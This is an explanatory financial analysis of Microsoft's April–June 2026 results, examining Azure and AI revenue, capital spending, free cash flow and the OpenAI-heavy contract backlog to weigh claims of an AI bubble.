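# Microsoft's July 2026 results and the question of an AI bubble

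## What Microsoft reported in July 2026 and why it bears on the bubble question

Microsoft sells software, online services and computing power, and is one of a handful of companies building the large data centers that run artificial intelligence. On July 29, 2026, it published its results for April through June. By then, many investors had begun to ask whether AI was a bubble, meaning that share prices or investment had risen beyond what later earnings could justify. Because Microsoft both builds data centers and sells what they produce, its accounts let outsiders compare some of the spending on AI with some of the revenue from it.

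### The figures

Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $90.0 billion for the quarter, up 18% from a year earlier. Revenue is the value of what a company sold, before costs. Subtracting the cost of delivering those sales ($29.5 billion), research and development ($10.0 billion), and marketing and administration ($9.9 billion) leaves $40.6 billion in operating income, the profit from running the business. Operating income also rose 18%.

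| | April–June 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Year to June 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90.0 billion | +18% | $331.8 billion | +18% |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | +18% | $155.2 billion | +21% |
| Net income | $35.8 billion | +31% | $133.7 billion | +31% |
| Azure revenue | undisclosed | +43% | over $100 billion | +41% |

Exchange rates added about half a percentage point to Microsoft's sales growth. When the dollar weakens, the same sales in euros or yen convert into more dollars. To remove this effect, Microsoft converts the latest foreign sales at the previous year's exchange rates and calls the result "constant currency". The adjustment subtracts $391 million, which leaves $89.6 billion against $76.4 billion a year earlier. Sales rose 17.2% in constant currency and 17.7% without the adjustment, which the headlines rounded to 17% and 18%.

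Net income, the profit after tax, grew much faster, but it is a poor guide here because, unlike operating income, it includes gains and losses on investments. The quarter's figure includes a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while losses on its stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reduced the figure a year earlier.

Azure is Microsoft's business of renting out computing power, storage and AI models over the internet. A bank, for example, can run its systems on Microsoft's servers instead of owning its own, and pay for what it uses. For AI, a customer can rent specialized chips to train or run its own model, or send requests to a ready-made model and pay for the answers. Azure offers 11,000 ready-made models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, according to *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone*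 (Gerut, 2026).

"Microsoft Cloud" is a wider total that combines Azure with online Office subscriptions and other online services. It came to $59.3 billion in the quarter and grew 27%. A growth rate given for Microsoft's "cloud" may refer to either this total or Azure alone. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a $30-a-month AI assistant for the Office programs, is a separate product from Azure.

Microsoft does not usually disclose Azure's revenue, as Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high* pointed out, and gives only a growth rate each quarter. It first disclosed a full-year figure in July 2025, when Reuters reported annual sales of more than $75 billion. A year later, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Azure had passed $100 billion, up 41%. Multiplying $75 billion by 1.41 gives about $106 billion, and the true figure may be slightly higher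 because the 2025 total was more than $75 billion.

### Fiscal years, guidance and estimates

Microsoft's fiscal year 2026 ran from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, so April to June 2026 was its fourth quarter and July to September 2026 falls in fiscal 2027. Microsoft forecasts its capital spending for calendar year 2026, which covers the second half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027. That forecast therefore can't be compared directly with the $331.8 billion of revenue in the table.

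Along with its results, Microsoft publishes a forecast called guidance. Its revenue forecast for July to September 2026 was a range with a midpoint of $90.4 billion, according to the Reuters article *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* (Sophia, Nellis and Soni, 2026). That is about 16% more than the $77.7 billion of a year earlier. Analysts at banks and brokerages make their own forecasts, which data companies combine into a "consensus". In newspaper reports, "beat expectations" usually means that Microsoft beat this consensus.

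The consensus estimate depends on the source, though. Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, cited a survey by the data company FactSet in which analysts expected revenue of $87.62 billion. Axios, in *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026), cited a figure of $86 billion from Yahoo Finance. Microsoft therefore beat the first estimate by $2.4 billion and the second by $4.0 billion. Analysts also revise their estimates in response to news. By early August, they had raised their forecast for the next quarter by 0.7%, to $90.7 billion, a little above the midpoint of Microsoft's own range (S&P Global, 2026).

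Microsoft reported profit of $4.74 a share, excluding the effect of its OpenAI stake, while analysts had expected $4.24. But Microsoft also disclosed that one-off items, including the Anthropic gain and lower-than-planned costs for a voluntary retirement program, had added 27 cents compared with its guidance. Without them, profit was $4.47 a share, which beat expectations by 23 cents instead of 50, unless analysts had already allowed for some of the items. That is still a good result, but it only compares profit with a recent forecast, and a forecast could be exactly right even if the investment behind the profit lost money.

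### Why the money goes out first

A company that wants to sell AI computing has to find land and electricity, put up a building, and buy and install the chips before any customer pays. Fortune reported in the spring of 2025 that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, put the lead time for data center decisions at two to seven years. *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2026 that data centers under construction typically need about two more years before they bring in revenue. On those timings, much of the capacity that earned Azure's revenue in June 2026 resulted from decisions made in 2024 or earlier, and the return on a site chosen in 2026 depends on customer demand in 2028 and after.

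The accounting for this delay can mislead. Microsoft's capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips, was $41 billion in the quarter. Only a small part of such spending reduces profit at once, because depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years the company expects to use it. If a company pays $12 billion for chips that it expects to use for six years, the cash leaves immediately, but operating income falls by only $2 billion a year. While spending is rising, profits therefore look stronger than cash flow. If spending then levels off, depreciation on earlier purchases continues to reduce profits.

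Microsoft's operating income rose 18% in the quarter, but its free cash flow fell 23%, to $19.6 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a company takes in from its operations minus the cash it pays for property and equipment. It counts that spending when the cash is paid, while operating income counts it gradually as depreciation.

Microsoft rents many of its data centers, and how it classifies the leases also affects its reported capital expenditure. It includes finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases, but leaves out operating leases, which are treated like rent. Moving a lease from one class to the other therefore changes reported spending even though the data centers stay the same. In July Microsoft made an accounting change that had this effect. Its forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion, but Hood told investors that the plans themselves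 were "unchanged", Huamani reported.

### What Reuters claimed

Two Reuters reports on Microsoft, written nine months apart, are easy to confuse because each covered a quarter in which revenue grew 18%. In the earlier one, a copy of which was carried by the radio station WMBD, Reuters described businesses as "still splurging on artificial intelligence services despite fears of a bubble". That report covered July to September 2025, when revenue was $77.7 billion; investingLive's *Microsoft beat earnings and revenue forecasts, powered by continued strength in Azure* (2025) dates those results to October 29, 2025.

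The July 2026 report by Sophia and colleagues called the figures "a sign Microsoft's massive AI spending bets were paying off" and mentioned a fear of "capacity overbuild", but it did not use the word "bubble". The trade site techpartner.news reprinted the article under their names. The Star of Malaysia, as *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), and The Standard of Hong Kong, as *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*, carried nearly the same text and credited Reuters.

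The two reports make different claims. One is that businesses are still buying AI services, which is compatible with a bubble because people keep buying in every bubble until it ends. The other, that the bets are "paying off", is stronger because it implies that the returns are starting to justify the cost.

Sophia and colleagues offered several pieces of evidence for the stronger claim. Azure grew 43%, while analysts had expected just under 40%, and Microsoft forecast 45% for the next quarter. Microsoft's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rose from $627 billion to $678 billion in three months. Microsoft attributed the whole increase to customers other than "frontier model companies", its term for the leading US developers of AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Paid Copilot seats rose from 20 million to more than 30 million. Free cash flow was lower than a year before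 but well above the $13.44 billion that analysts had forecast.

Big technology companies planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and this spending had strained their cash flows. Microsoft had also signed data center leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet begun.

The growth and the backlog are good evidence of demand. Much of the rest compares an outcome with a forecast, and the article gives no figure for what Azure earns after paying for its own equipment. It is fair to call the results "a sign" that the bets are paying off, but whether they are depends on costs that the article does not work through.

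### Three claims in one word

In October 2025 Reuters gave three reasons to doubt that the boom would last: circular deals, soaring valuations and thin evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. These correspond roughly to three claims people make when they call AI a bubble. Some mean that share prices are too high, some that companies are building more capacity than anyone will use profitably, and some that the building depends on fragile financing. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

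A share is worth what the company will eventually earn for its owners, so its price is too high if buyers expect earnings that never come. Even if a business is sound, with full data centers and content customers, people who paid too much for its shares will lose money. Microsoft's results show one company's current earnings, which are a necessary but small part of valuing its shares. They cannot settle what its earnings in 2030 are worth, and they have very little bearing on the price of other companies' shares. Microsoft is also an unusual example of market mania, because its share price had fallen 18% in 2026 before the results came out.

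The accounts provide more evidence about overbuilding. Capacity can lose money because the machines sit idle, or because they are busy but rented at prices that don't cover their cost. Idle machines were clearly not Microsoft's problem in mid-2026, since it was short of capacity and expected to remain so until at least the end of the year. Sophia and colleagues reported that it had to choose between running its own AI products and renting the same machines to Azure customers. Checking whether prices covered costs takes more work, because it requires comparing revenue with depreciation and running costs.

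Even a real shortage settles less than it seems to. When data centers take years to plan and build, a shortage is exactly what prompts every builder to order at once, and the orders arrive together later. Some of the leases that Microsoft has signed do not start until fiscal 2033. (The company did warn in its July release that some investments "may not achieve expected returns", but this comes from a long list of standard legal cautions that also covers catastrophic events, and it deserves little weight.)

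Financing is fragile when the builders, or the customers they depend on, need money that could suddenly stop. Heavy borrowing is the familiar example. Another is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it, so some of the supplier's revenue began as its own money. Microsoft's results partly address this worry. Over fiscal 2026 its long-term debt, including the part due within a year, fell from $43.2 billion to $40.3 billion, and its cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion. So it was drawing on savings to some extent but not relying on the bond market, although the debt figure excludes its lease obligations. Its accounts cannot show whether its customers will have the money to meet their commitments, and Microsoft's stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic make that question harder to dismiss.

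Microsoft came into the AI boom with a very profitable software business and a vast number of customers already paying it every month. Other companies are more financially stretched. In the same round of results, Google had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public, 财联社 reported. By late October, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders. A good quarter at Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the industry is sound. A bad quarter would have been stronger evidence of a bubble, because if a company with Microsoft's advantages could not earn a return on AI, it would be hard to see which company could.

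The questions to put to the accounts run from Microsoft's own sales outward to its customers, its rivals and the market:

| Question | Where to look | Which claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the growth came from Azure and AI? | Revenue by business, Azure's growth rate | Overbuilding |
| Who are the customers, and how much have they promised to spend? | Backlog, and the part owed by frontier model companies | Overbuilding, fragile financing |
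| How much does Microsoft spend on data centers and chips? | Capital expenditure, leases, free cash flow | Overbuilding, fragile financing |
| Do the profits hold up after the cost of the equipment? | Operating income, depreciation | Overbuilding |
| Do business customers gain enough to keep paying? | Copilot seats, and evidence from outside the accounts | Overbuilding |
| How does Microsoft compare with the other large spenders? | Rivals' growth, spending and cash flow | Overbuilding, fragile financing |
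| Does the whole picture fit a bubble? | Share prices against earnings, later results | All three |

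## How much of the growth came from Azure and AI

Microsoft's revenue for April to June 2026 was $13.6 billion higher than a year earlier. At the time, the company divided its sales into three segments. Intelligent Cloud consisted of Azure, support services, and server software that customers run on their own machines. Productivity and Business Processes covered Office, LinkedIn and Dynamics, which is business software for tasks such as accounting and managing sales. More Personal Computing covered Windows, Xbox and search advertising. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

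| Segment | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change | Growth | Points of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Cloud | $29.9 billion | $39.3 billion | +$9.4 billion | +32% | 12.3 |
| Productivity and Business Processes | $33.1 billion | $37.8 billion | +$4.7 billion | +14% | 6.2 |
| More Personal Computing | $13.5 billion | $12.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | −4% | −0.8 |
| Microsoft | $76.4 billion | $90.0 billion | +$13.6 billion | +18% | 17.7 |

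The last column divides each segment's change by the whole company's revenue a year earlier. For Intelligent Cloud, $9.4 billion divided by $76.4 billion is 12.3 percentage points. More than two thirds of Microsoft's growth therefore came from a segment that had brought in 39% of its revenue. (Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Microsoft's 18% revenue growth is a weighted average of its three segments. Intelligent Cloud grew by almost a third, one segment grew moderately and one shrank. Because Intelligent Cloud grew fastest, its share of revenue rose from 39% to 44% in a year, and its growth rate now has more weight in the total. If all three segments repeated their growth rates for another year, Microsoft's total growth would still rise to 19%.

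The decline in More Personal Computing has little bearing on whether AI spending pays off. Xbox revenue fell by $0.5 billion and Windows and devices by $0.3 billion, while search advertising rose by $0.3 billion. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) attributed the fall in Windows to weak PC demand and a strong year-earlier quarter, when people were buying new machines because support for Windows 10 was about to end.

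In Productivity and Business Processes, Microsoft 365 for businesses supplied $3.6 billion of the $4.7 billion increase. Subscriptions to the Copilot assistant and the accounting for some contracts both contributed. Revenue from licences for Microsoft 365 software that customers install themselves rose 19%, largely because Microsoft could count more of the value of several big, long contracts immediately.

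### Azure in dollars

In July, outsiders could only estimate Azure's fiscal 2026 revenue, which they put at about $106 billion. Five weeks later, the September filing gave Azure's revenue in dollars for each of the previous eight quarters. The four quarters of fiscal 2026 add up to $101.9 billion, 40% more than the $72.6 billion of the year before.

The two totals differ by about $4 billion because Microsoft changed the definition of Azure in the same filing. It moved three groups of products out:

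- GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and other online services for developers, which now count as part of Microsoft 365
- Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, which also went to Microsoft 365
- online services for healthcare and life sciences, which went to a new category called Industry solutions

The change was part of a larger reorganization of Microsoft's accounts, which from July 2026 have two segments instead of three. Agents and Infra combines Azure with Office, Dynamics, LinkedIn's recruiting products, software licences and consulting. Devices and Consumer contains Windows, Xbox and advertising. Microsoft first reported results in this form in October.

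The new definition slightly lowered Azure's growth rate for April to June 2026, from 43% to 42%, and left the rates for the previous three quarters unchanged after rounding. It raised that quarter's growth for the business version of Microsoft 365's online service from 14% to 16%, because that business now includes GitHub. Companies sometimes redraw their segments to make a weak business look better, but this change didn't do that for Azure, and the dollar figures are a real improvement.

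Microsoft's new segments make Azure's results harder to isolate. Azure dominated the old Intelligent Cloud segment, but the new Agents and Infra segment also includes all of Office, which needs far less equipment per dollar of sales. eWEEK's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) notes that Microsoft still doesn't disclose a profit margin for Azure alone.

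The table below combines the restated figures with the old growth rates from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* and the results for July to September 2026. The last column compares Azure's increase with Microsoft's.

| Quarter | Azure growth, old definition | Azure growth, new definition | Azure revenue, new definition | Increase on a year earlier | Share of Microsoft's total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
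| April–June 2025 | 39% | not published | $20.7 billion | not published | not published |
| July–September 2025 | 40% | 40% | $22.4 billion | $6.4 billion | 53% |
| October–December 2025 | 39% | 39% | $24.1 billion | $6.8 billion | 58% |
| January–March 2026 | 40% | 40% | $26.0 billion | $7.5 billion | 58% |
| April–June 2026 | 43% | 42% | $29.4 billion | $8.7 billion | 64% |
| July–September 2026 | not published | 48% | $33.2 billion | $10.8 billion | 74% |

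Azure grew by 33%, 31% and 33% in the three quarters up to March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Growth then jumped to 39%, stayed near 40% for a year, and accelerated again in the spring of 2026. The weaker dollar added a percentage point in each of the three quarters from July 2025 to March 2026 and nothing noticeable after that, so growth in those quarters looks slightly higher than it was.

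The $33.2 billion figure comes from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Bishop described it as the first quarterly Azure revenue Microsoft had reported. It was the first released with new results, but the September filing had already given revenue for earlier quarters, including $22.4 billion for July to September 2025. Azure revenue therefore grew by $10.8 billion in a year. Microsoft's total revenue rose 19% to $92.3 billion over the same period, according to its *FY27 Q1* press release, and Azure supplied almost three quarters of that $14.6 billion increase.

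Everything else Microsoft sells added only $3.8 billion. Azure's growth rose from 40% in July to September 2025 to 48% a year later, while growth in the rest of the company, calculated by subtracting Azure from the total, fell from 12% to 7%. Microsoft's overall growth rose only from 18% to 19% because Azure's faster growth offset the slowdown elsewhere.

So Microsoft's steady total revenue growth depends more and more on Azure, which accounted for 36% of revenue by September 2026. If Azure's growth dropped to 20% while the rest of Microsoft continued to grow at 7%, total growth would be about 12%. Such a drop would remove most of what made the July results look impressive, though it wouldn't prove that AI had been a bubble.

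### Why Azure revenue is not AI revenue

Azure predates the AI boom, and its customers also rent ordinary servers, storage, databases and virtual desktops. Many of them would do so even without the boom, so Azure's growth doesn't measure demand for AI alone, though news reports often treat it that way.

Microsoft also earns AI revenue outside Azure. Azure revenue never included Microsoft 365 Copilot, and since Microsoft changed the definition, it also excludes GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers and one of the company's best-known AI products. This makes Azure revenue a slightly worse measure of AI revenue than it was under the old definition.

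Microsoft used to disclose how much of Azure's growth came from AI. For January to March 2025, its *Intelligent Cloud* commentary attributed 16 of Azure's 33 percentage points of growth to AI services, or almost half. By October 2025, Microsoft no longer disclosed this figure, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyzes the company.

The best substitute is a figure from April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) told investors that its AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123%. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. A business that sells $3 billion in a month has a run rate of $36 billion, even if it sold much less in each of the previous eleven months. Microsoft's AI revenue for the whole of fiscal 2026 was therefore probably lower than $37 billion.

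Microsoft did not define "AI business". The figure presumably covers AI services on Azure and products such as Copilot, since the company presents the two together. It is unclear how much of a bundle that includes Copilot would count, or whether Microsoft includes a database that a customer rents only because an AI application needs it. The company gave no new total in July or October, but it reported that revenue from Foundry, the Azure service for choosing AI models and building applications with them, had more than doubled in the year to June and more than tripled in the year to September. These rates suggest that AI revenue kept growing quickly, but Microsoft did not give Foundry's revenue in dollars.

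By a rough calculation from Microsoft's undefined AI run rate, AI supplied about 40% of the company's revenue growth in the first quarter of 2026 and made up about 11% of its sales. The annual run rate was $37 billion, up 123% from about $16.6 billion a year earlier. Dividing both by four gives AI revenue of roughly $9.3 billion for the quarter and $4.1 billion for the same quarter of 2025, an increase of $5.1 billion. Microsoft's total revenue rose by $12.8 billion over the same period. If Microsoft based the run rate on March alone, AI's true shares of growth and sales were somewhat smaller.

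AI accounted for at most about two thirds of the $7.5 billion increase in Azure's revenue in the quarter. Microsoft's new AI revenue was $5.1 billion, and not all of it came through Azure. At least about a third of the increase therefore came from services that Microsoft does not count as AI.

That remainder may still depend on AI indirectly. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, use conventional servers to look up records, run ordinary software and store their results. In July Microsoft reported that revenue from its online version of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, had risen 55%, and that the number of PostgreSQL customers who also used Foundry had risen 80%. If companies cut back on AI, Microsoft would lose some of this conventional revenue too, so the $37 billion is probably too low a measure of its exposure to an AI downturn.

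Microsoft's AI revenue also appears to come largely from a few customers. The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026) cited an estimate by the investment bank Stifel that OpenAI alone accounted for about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026.

### What pushed growth up to 43%

In April, Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow 39% to 40% in the coming quarter, excluding currency effects. It grew 43%. Each percentage point of growth was worth about $210 million, so Azure brought in roughly $600 million to $800 million more than forecast. By Microsoft's account, the extra growth came from finding ways to meet demand that existed before the quarter began.

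When a company can sell everything it is able to run, its revenue is roughly the product of three things:

machines in service × work done per machine × price per unit of work

Growth in the number of machines, the work each one does and the price of that work compounds. If a cloud company had 30% more machines than a year earlier, got 5% more work out of each and charged 5% more for that work, its revenue would rise 43%, since 1.30 × 1.05 × 1.05 is about 1.43. The 30% and 5% figures are invented, and Microsoft does not publish the real ones, but each cause it gave for the 43% growth falls under one of these three factors.

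The number of machines Microsoft has limits how much Azure can grow. Microsoft opened 31 data centers in the quarter and 88 in the fiscal year, and it expected to double its capacity in two years. Doubling in two years means growing about 41% a year, the same rate at which Azure's revenue grew in fiscal 2026. The match is partly a coincidence, because the same machines also run Copilot and Microsoft's own research, but it is what one would expect if Azure grows about as fast as Microsoft can install equipment.

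Azure also gets only part of each delivery of new equipment. In April, Hood said the rest goes to Microsoft's own applications, research and development, and replacing worn-out servers. Giving more machines to Copilot would lower Azure's growth even if customer demand stayed the same, so a change of one or two points in either direction is weak evidence of a change in demand.

The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft predicted. In July 2025 Hood expected it to ease during fiscal 2026, Directions on Microsoft reported, but by October the company had dropped that forecast.

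Microsoft's claim that demand exceeds supply has some support, although every supplier likes to say this. Microsoft sold the extra capacity it found within the same quarter, which would have been difficult if customers had not been waiting. Hood also pointed to prices in the spot market, where companies rent computing power at short notice. However, Microsoft said in October that its engineers had found and sold underused capacity on its CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, so some of its computing power had been partly idle even though it was short overall.

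Over fiscal 2026, Microsoft cut its "dock-to-live" time, the time from a chip's delivery to its first use, by nearly half in its largest regions for GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI work. If a batch of chips can earn $1 million a week, getting it running in four weeks instead of eight brings in an extra $4 million in the first eight weeks. After that, the batch earns the same as it would have anyway. Because new batches arrive constantly, faster installation permanently raises the level of revenue, but it raises the growth rate only while the delay is getting shorter.

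Microsoft reported that its systems could handle four times as much Copilot work on the same equipment as at the start of the year. Some of that improvement went into serving more Copilot use, and some presumably freed machines for Azure customers. When an analyst asked in July whether supply had eased or Microsoft was simply executing better, Hood said that constraints remained and that efficiency gains were "quickly monetized", according to Microsoft's transcript.

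Of the causes of growth, greater efficiency is the most reassuring about a bubble, because it brings in extra revenue with hardly any extra equipment. But if each machine can do much more work, the world needs fewer machines for any given amount of AI. The data centers now under construction will therefore pay off only if use grows faster than efficiency, as it has so far.

GitHub Copilot switched to charging by use on June 1. Until then, heavy users had been driving up Microsoft's costs without paying correspondingly more. The new pricing applied for only one month of the quarter, but it brought in more revenue than Microsoft had expected. That revenue counted toward Azure's because GitHub Copilot was still part of Azure at the time.

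Without GitHub and the other products removed by the change of definition, Azure grew 42% instead of 43%. Allowing for rounding, those products added between half a point and a point and a half to the growth rate, so the new pricing probably added about one point. The other two or three points of the surprise came from installation and efficiency, and Microsoft has not published anything that would separate the two.

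Growth from pricing is different evidence from growth from extra use. When a company starts charging for something it used to give away, revenue rises at once, but it takes longer to see whether customers cut back. Customers did not appear to cut back in this case. By October, use of the paid credits for GitHub's AI agents had more than doubled since the switch, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

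### The July forecast and the October result

In July Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow about 45% in July to September, excluding currency effects. The company changed its definition of Azure about two thirds of the way through that quarter and adjusted the forecast to 44% to 45% to match. Azure grew 48%, three to four points more than the adjusted forecast. The difference is roughly $700 million to $900 million, based on revenue of $22.4 billion a year earlier.

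Azure's growth rate rose six percentage points to 48%, from 42% in the previous quarter as restated, which is the right figure for comparison. GitHub Copilot did not contribute to the increase because it was no longer counted in Azure. An unexpected increase in new equipment did not cause it either. Some of the capacity Microsoft was renting from other companies arrived late, and Azure beat the forecast without it.

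Hood gave three reasons. GPU efficiency gains let Microsoft give Foundry customers more capacity, engineers put underused CPUs to work, and Azure earned more per token than expected. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write, and customers usually pay by the token. Nadella linked part of the demand to strong new models from OpenAI.

These causes differ in how long they are likely to last. Efficiency gains persist, though further gains may be harder to find, and renting out idle processors adds to growth only once. The price of tokens could easily fall again, because it depends on which models customers prefer and on competition between model developers. Hood acknowledged that the price can change within a quarter.

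Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow 49% to 50% in October to December 2026. Some of the delayed GPU capacity will not arrive until the first half of 2027, and Hood told analysts that meeting the forecast would require further efficiency gains that engineers had not yet found.

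## Who the customers are and how much they have promised to spend

At the end of June 2026, Microsoft's customers were under contract to spend a further $678 billion with the company. Microsoft calls this backlog its "commercial remaining performance obligation". It was 84% larger than a year earlier and about twice Microsoft's revenue for the whole of fiscal 2026. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog grew 25%.

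### How Microsoft counts the backlog

Suppose a hospital group signs a three-year contract worth $36 million, and Microsoft bills it at the start of each year. On the first day, the whole $36 million enters the backlog. Microsoft has invoiced $12 million of it, which accountants call unearned revenue, and will invoice the other $24 million later. Each month Microsoft provides the service and moves $1 million from the backlog to revenue. The backlog therefore rises when customers sign and falls as Microsoft delivers:

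closing backlog = opening backlog + new commitments − revenue earned from existing contracts

A customer who rents servers by the hour without promising anything adds to revenue but never to the backlog.

A signed contract is weaker evidence of demand than revenue. Revenue means that Microsoft has provided the service and is entitled to payment for it. A promise to buy computing power in 2030 becomes revenue only if Microsoft builds the capacity and the customer still has the money. The backlog total is also partly an estimate. In its annual report, Microsoft lists "potential renegotiation of commitments" among the things it must judge when calculating the figure. Microsoft (2026) said on its January earnings call that it reports the backlog net of reserves, so it has presumably already subtracted something for promises it doubts.

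Customers have prepaid little of Microsoft's backlog. The total in June, including consumer products, was $684 billion, of which $75.7 billion, or 11%, was unearned revenue. Most of that unearned revenue came from Office and related products. Intelligent Cloud, the segment that contained Azure, had $14.9 billion. Microsoft therefore has yet to bill customers for almost all of the big Azure commitments.

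Microsoft expected to earn about 30% of the backlog, or roughly $203 billion, within twelve months. That is 37% more than a year earlier and about three fifths of the company's fiscal 2026 sales. The other $475 billion, due later, had grown 112%. These growth rates imply that the part due within a year rose by about $55 billion and the later part by about $250 billion, so around four fifths of the backlog's growth is promised spending for July 2027 and after.

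Microsoft said the backlog's average duration was 2.3 years. If that means the average time until a dollar of backlog becomes revenue, the later part would become revenue after a little over three years on average, or around the middle of 2029.

| End of | Backlog | Change in the quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Growth without OpenAI | Growth in new bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $368 billion | – | – | – | +37% |
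| September 2025 | $392 billion | +$24 billion | +51% | – | +112% |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | +$233 billion | +110% | +28% | +230% |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | +$2 billion | +99% | +26% | −4% |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | +$51 billion | +84% | +25% | +10% |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | −$1 billion | +73% | – | – |

Bookings are the new commitments that customers make in a quarter. The figures through June come mostly from Microsoft's table of investor metrics and its earnings calls. Three-fourths of the increase since June 2025 came between October and December 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed large contracts.

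### How much of the backlog is OpenAI's

Microsoft did not give OpenAI's share of the backlog in July 2026, but the two growth rates imply that it was at least about a third. If OpenAI had no contracts in the June 2025 backlog, the whole $368 billion belonged to other customers. Their part then grew 25%, to $460 billion, which leaves $218 billion of the $678 billion total for OpenAI. If OpenAI did have contracts in the 2025 backlog, its share is now larger.

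The true figure must be higher if OpenAI already had contracts in June 2025. Each $1 billion of those contracts lowers the other customers' starting total by $1 billion and their total a year later by $1.25 billion, which adds $1.25 billion to OpenAI's total.

On its January call, Microsoft put OpenAI's share at approximately 45% of the $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion. The same subtraction would have given a minimum of only about $244 billion. The gap implies that OpenAI had about $29 billion of contracts in the backlog at the end of 2024. If it had a similar amount in June 2025, its share in June 2026 was about $254 billion, or 37%.

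Another estimate subtracts what OpenAI used between January and June, probably $12 billion to $15 billion, from the $281 billion. If OpenAI signed nothing new, that leaves nearly $270 billion, or about 40%. A reasonable guess for OpenAI's share in July is therefore 37% to 40%, slightly below January's.

OpenAI accounts for an even larger share of the increase. The backlog rose by $310 billion, or 84%, in the year to June 2026, and at least $218 billion of that rise, or 70%, came from OpenAI. The growth therefore mainly reflects OpenAI's plans.

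The more modest 25% figure for "other" customers includes Anthropic, which committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure. If nearly all of that was still outstanding in June, the backlog from everyone except these two companies grew by about 17%, roughly as fast as Microsoft's total revenue. That is healthy growth from a very large base, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary businesses are rushing to reserve computing power years ahead.

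### How much these companies already pay

OpenAI and Anthropic are also large sources of current revenue. In July, Microsoft told investors that "nearly 90%" of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the frontier model companies. That leaves a little over 10%, or just over $21 billion, from the frontier companies. If all of that were Azure revenue, it would be about a fifth of Azure's total.

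The annual report gives a more exact figure of $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI alone, which is 11.2% of Microsoft's cloud revenue. The two disclosures agree if "nearly 90%" means a little under 89%. OpenAI accounted for up to 24% of the $101.9 billion that Azure earned under its new definition.

"Up to" matters because the $24.1 billion includes both what OpenAI pays to use Azure and the share of its own sales that it gives Microsoft. The revenue share requires no extra servers from Microsoft and rises only when OpenAI's customers spend more. That makes it better evidence of real demand than the Azure payments, which can come from OpenAI's customers or its investors. Microsoft did not publish the split between Azure payments and revenue sharing.

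Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI sales at about 70%. That implies total AI sales of about $34 billion for the fiscal year, which fits the $37 billion annual rate Microsoft announced in April. On this estimate, all other customers bought only about $10 billion of AI products and services. The 70% may be somewhat too high, since OpenAI also runs some of its work on Microsoft's general-purpose processors, which Microsoft might not count as AI.

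Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI increased after July. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported from the quarterly filing that OpenAI brought in $10 billion between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from any of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licences and Surface devices, and was equivalent to as much as 30% of Azure's revenue.

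Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026. It was probably lower than that in July to September 2025, because it grew rapidly during the fiscal year. If so, OpenAI contributed at least $4 billion, or more than a quarter, of the $14.6 billion increase in Microsoft's quarterly revenue over the following year.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had committed to OpenAI, and it owned about 25% of the company.

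Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI on October 28, 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft extended its rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to buy from Microsoft's competitors.

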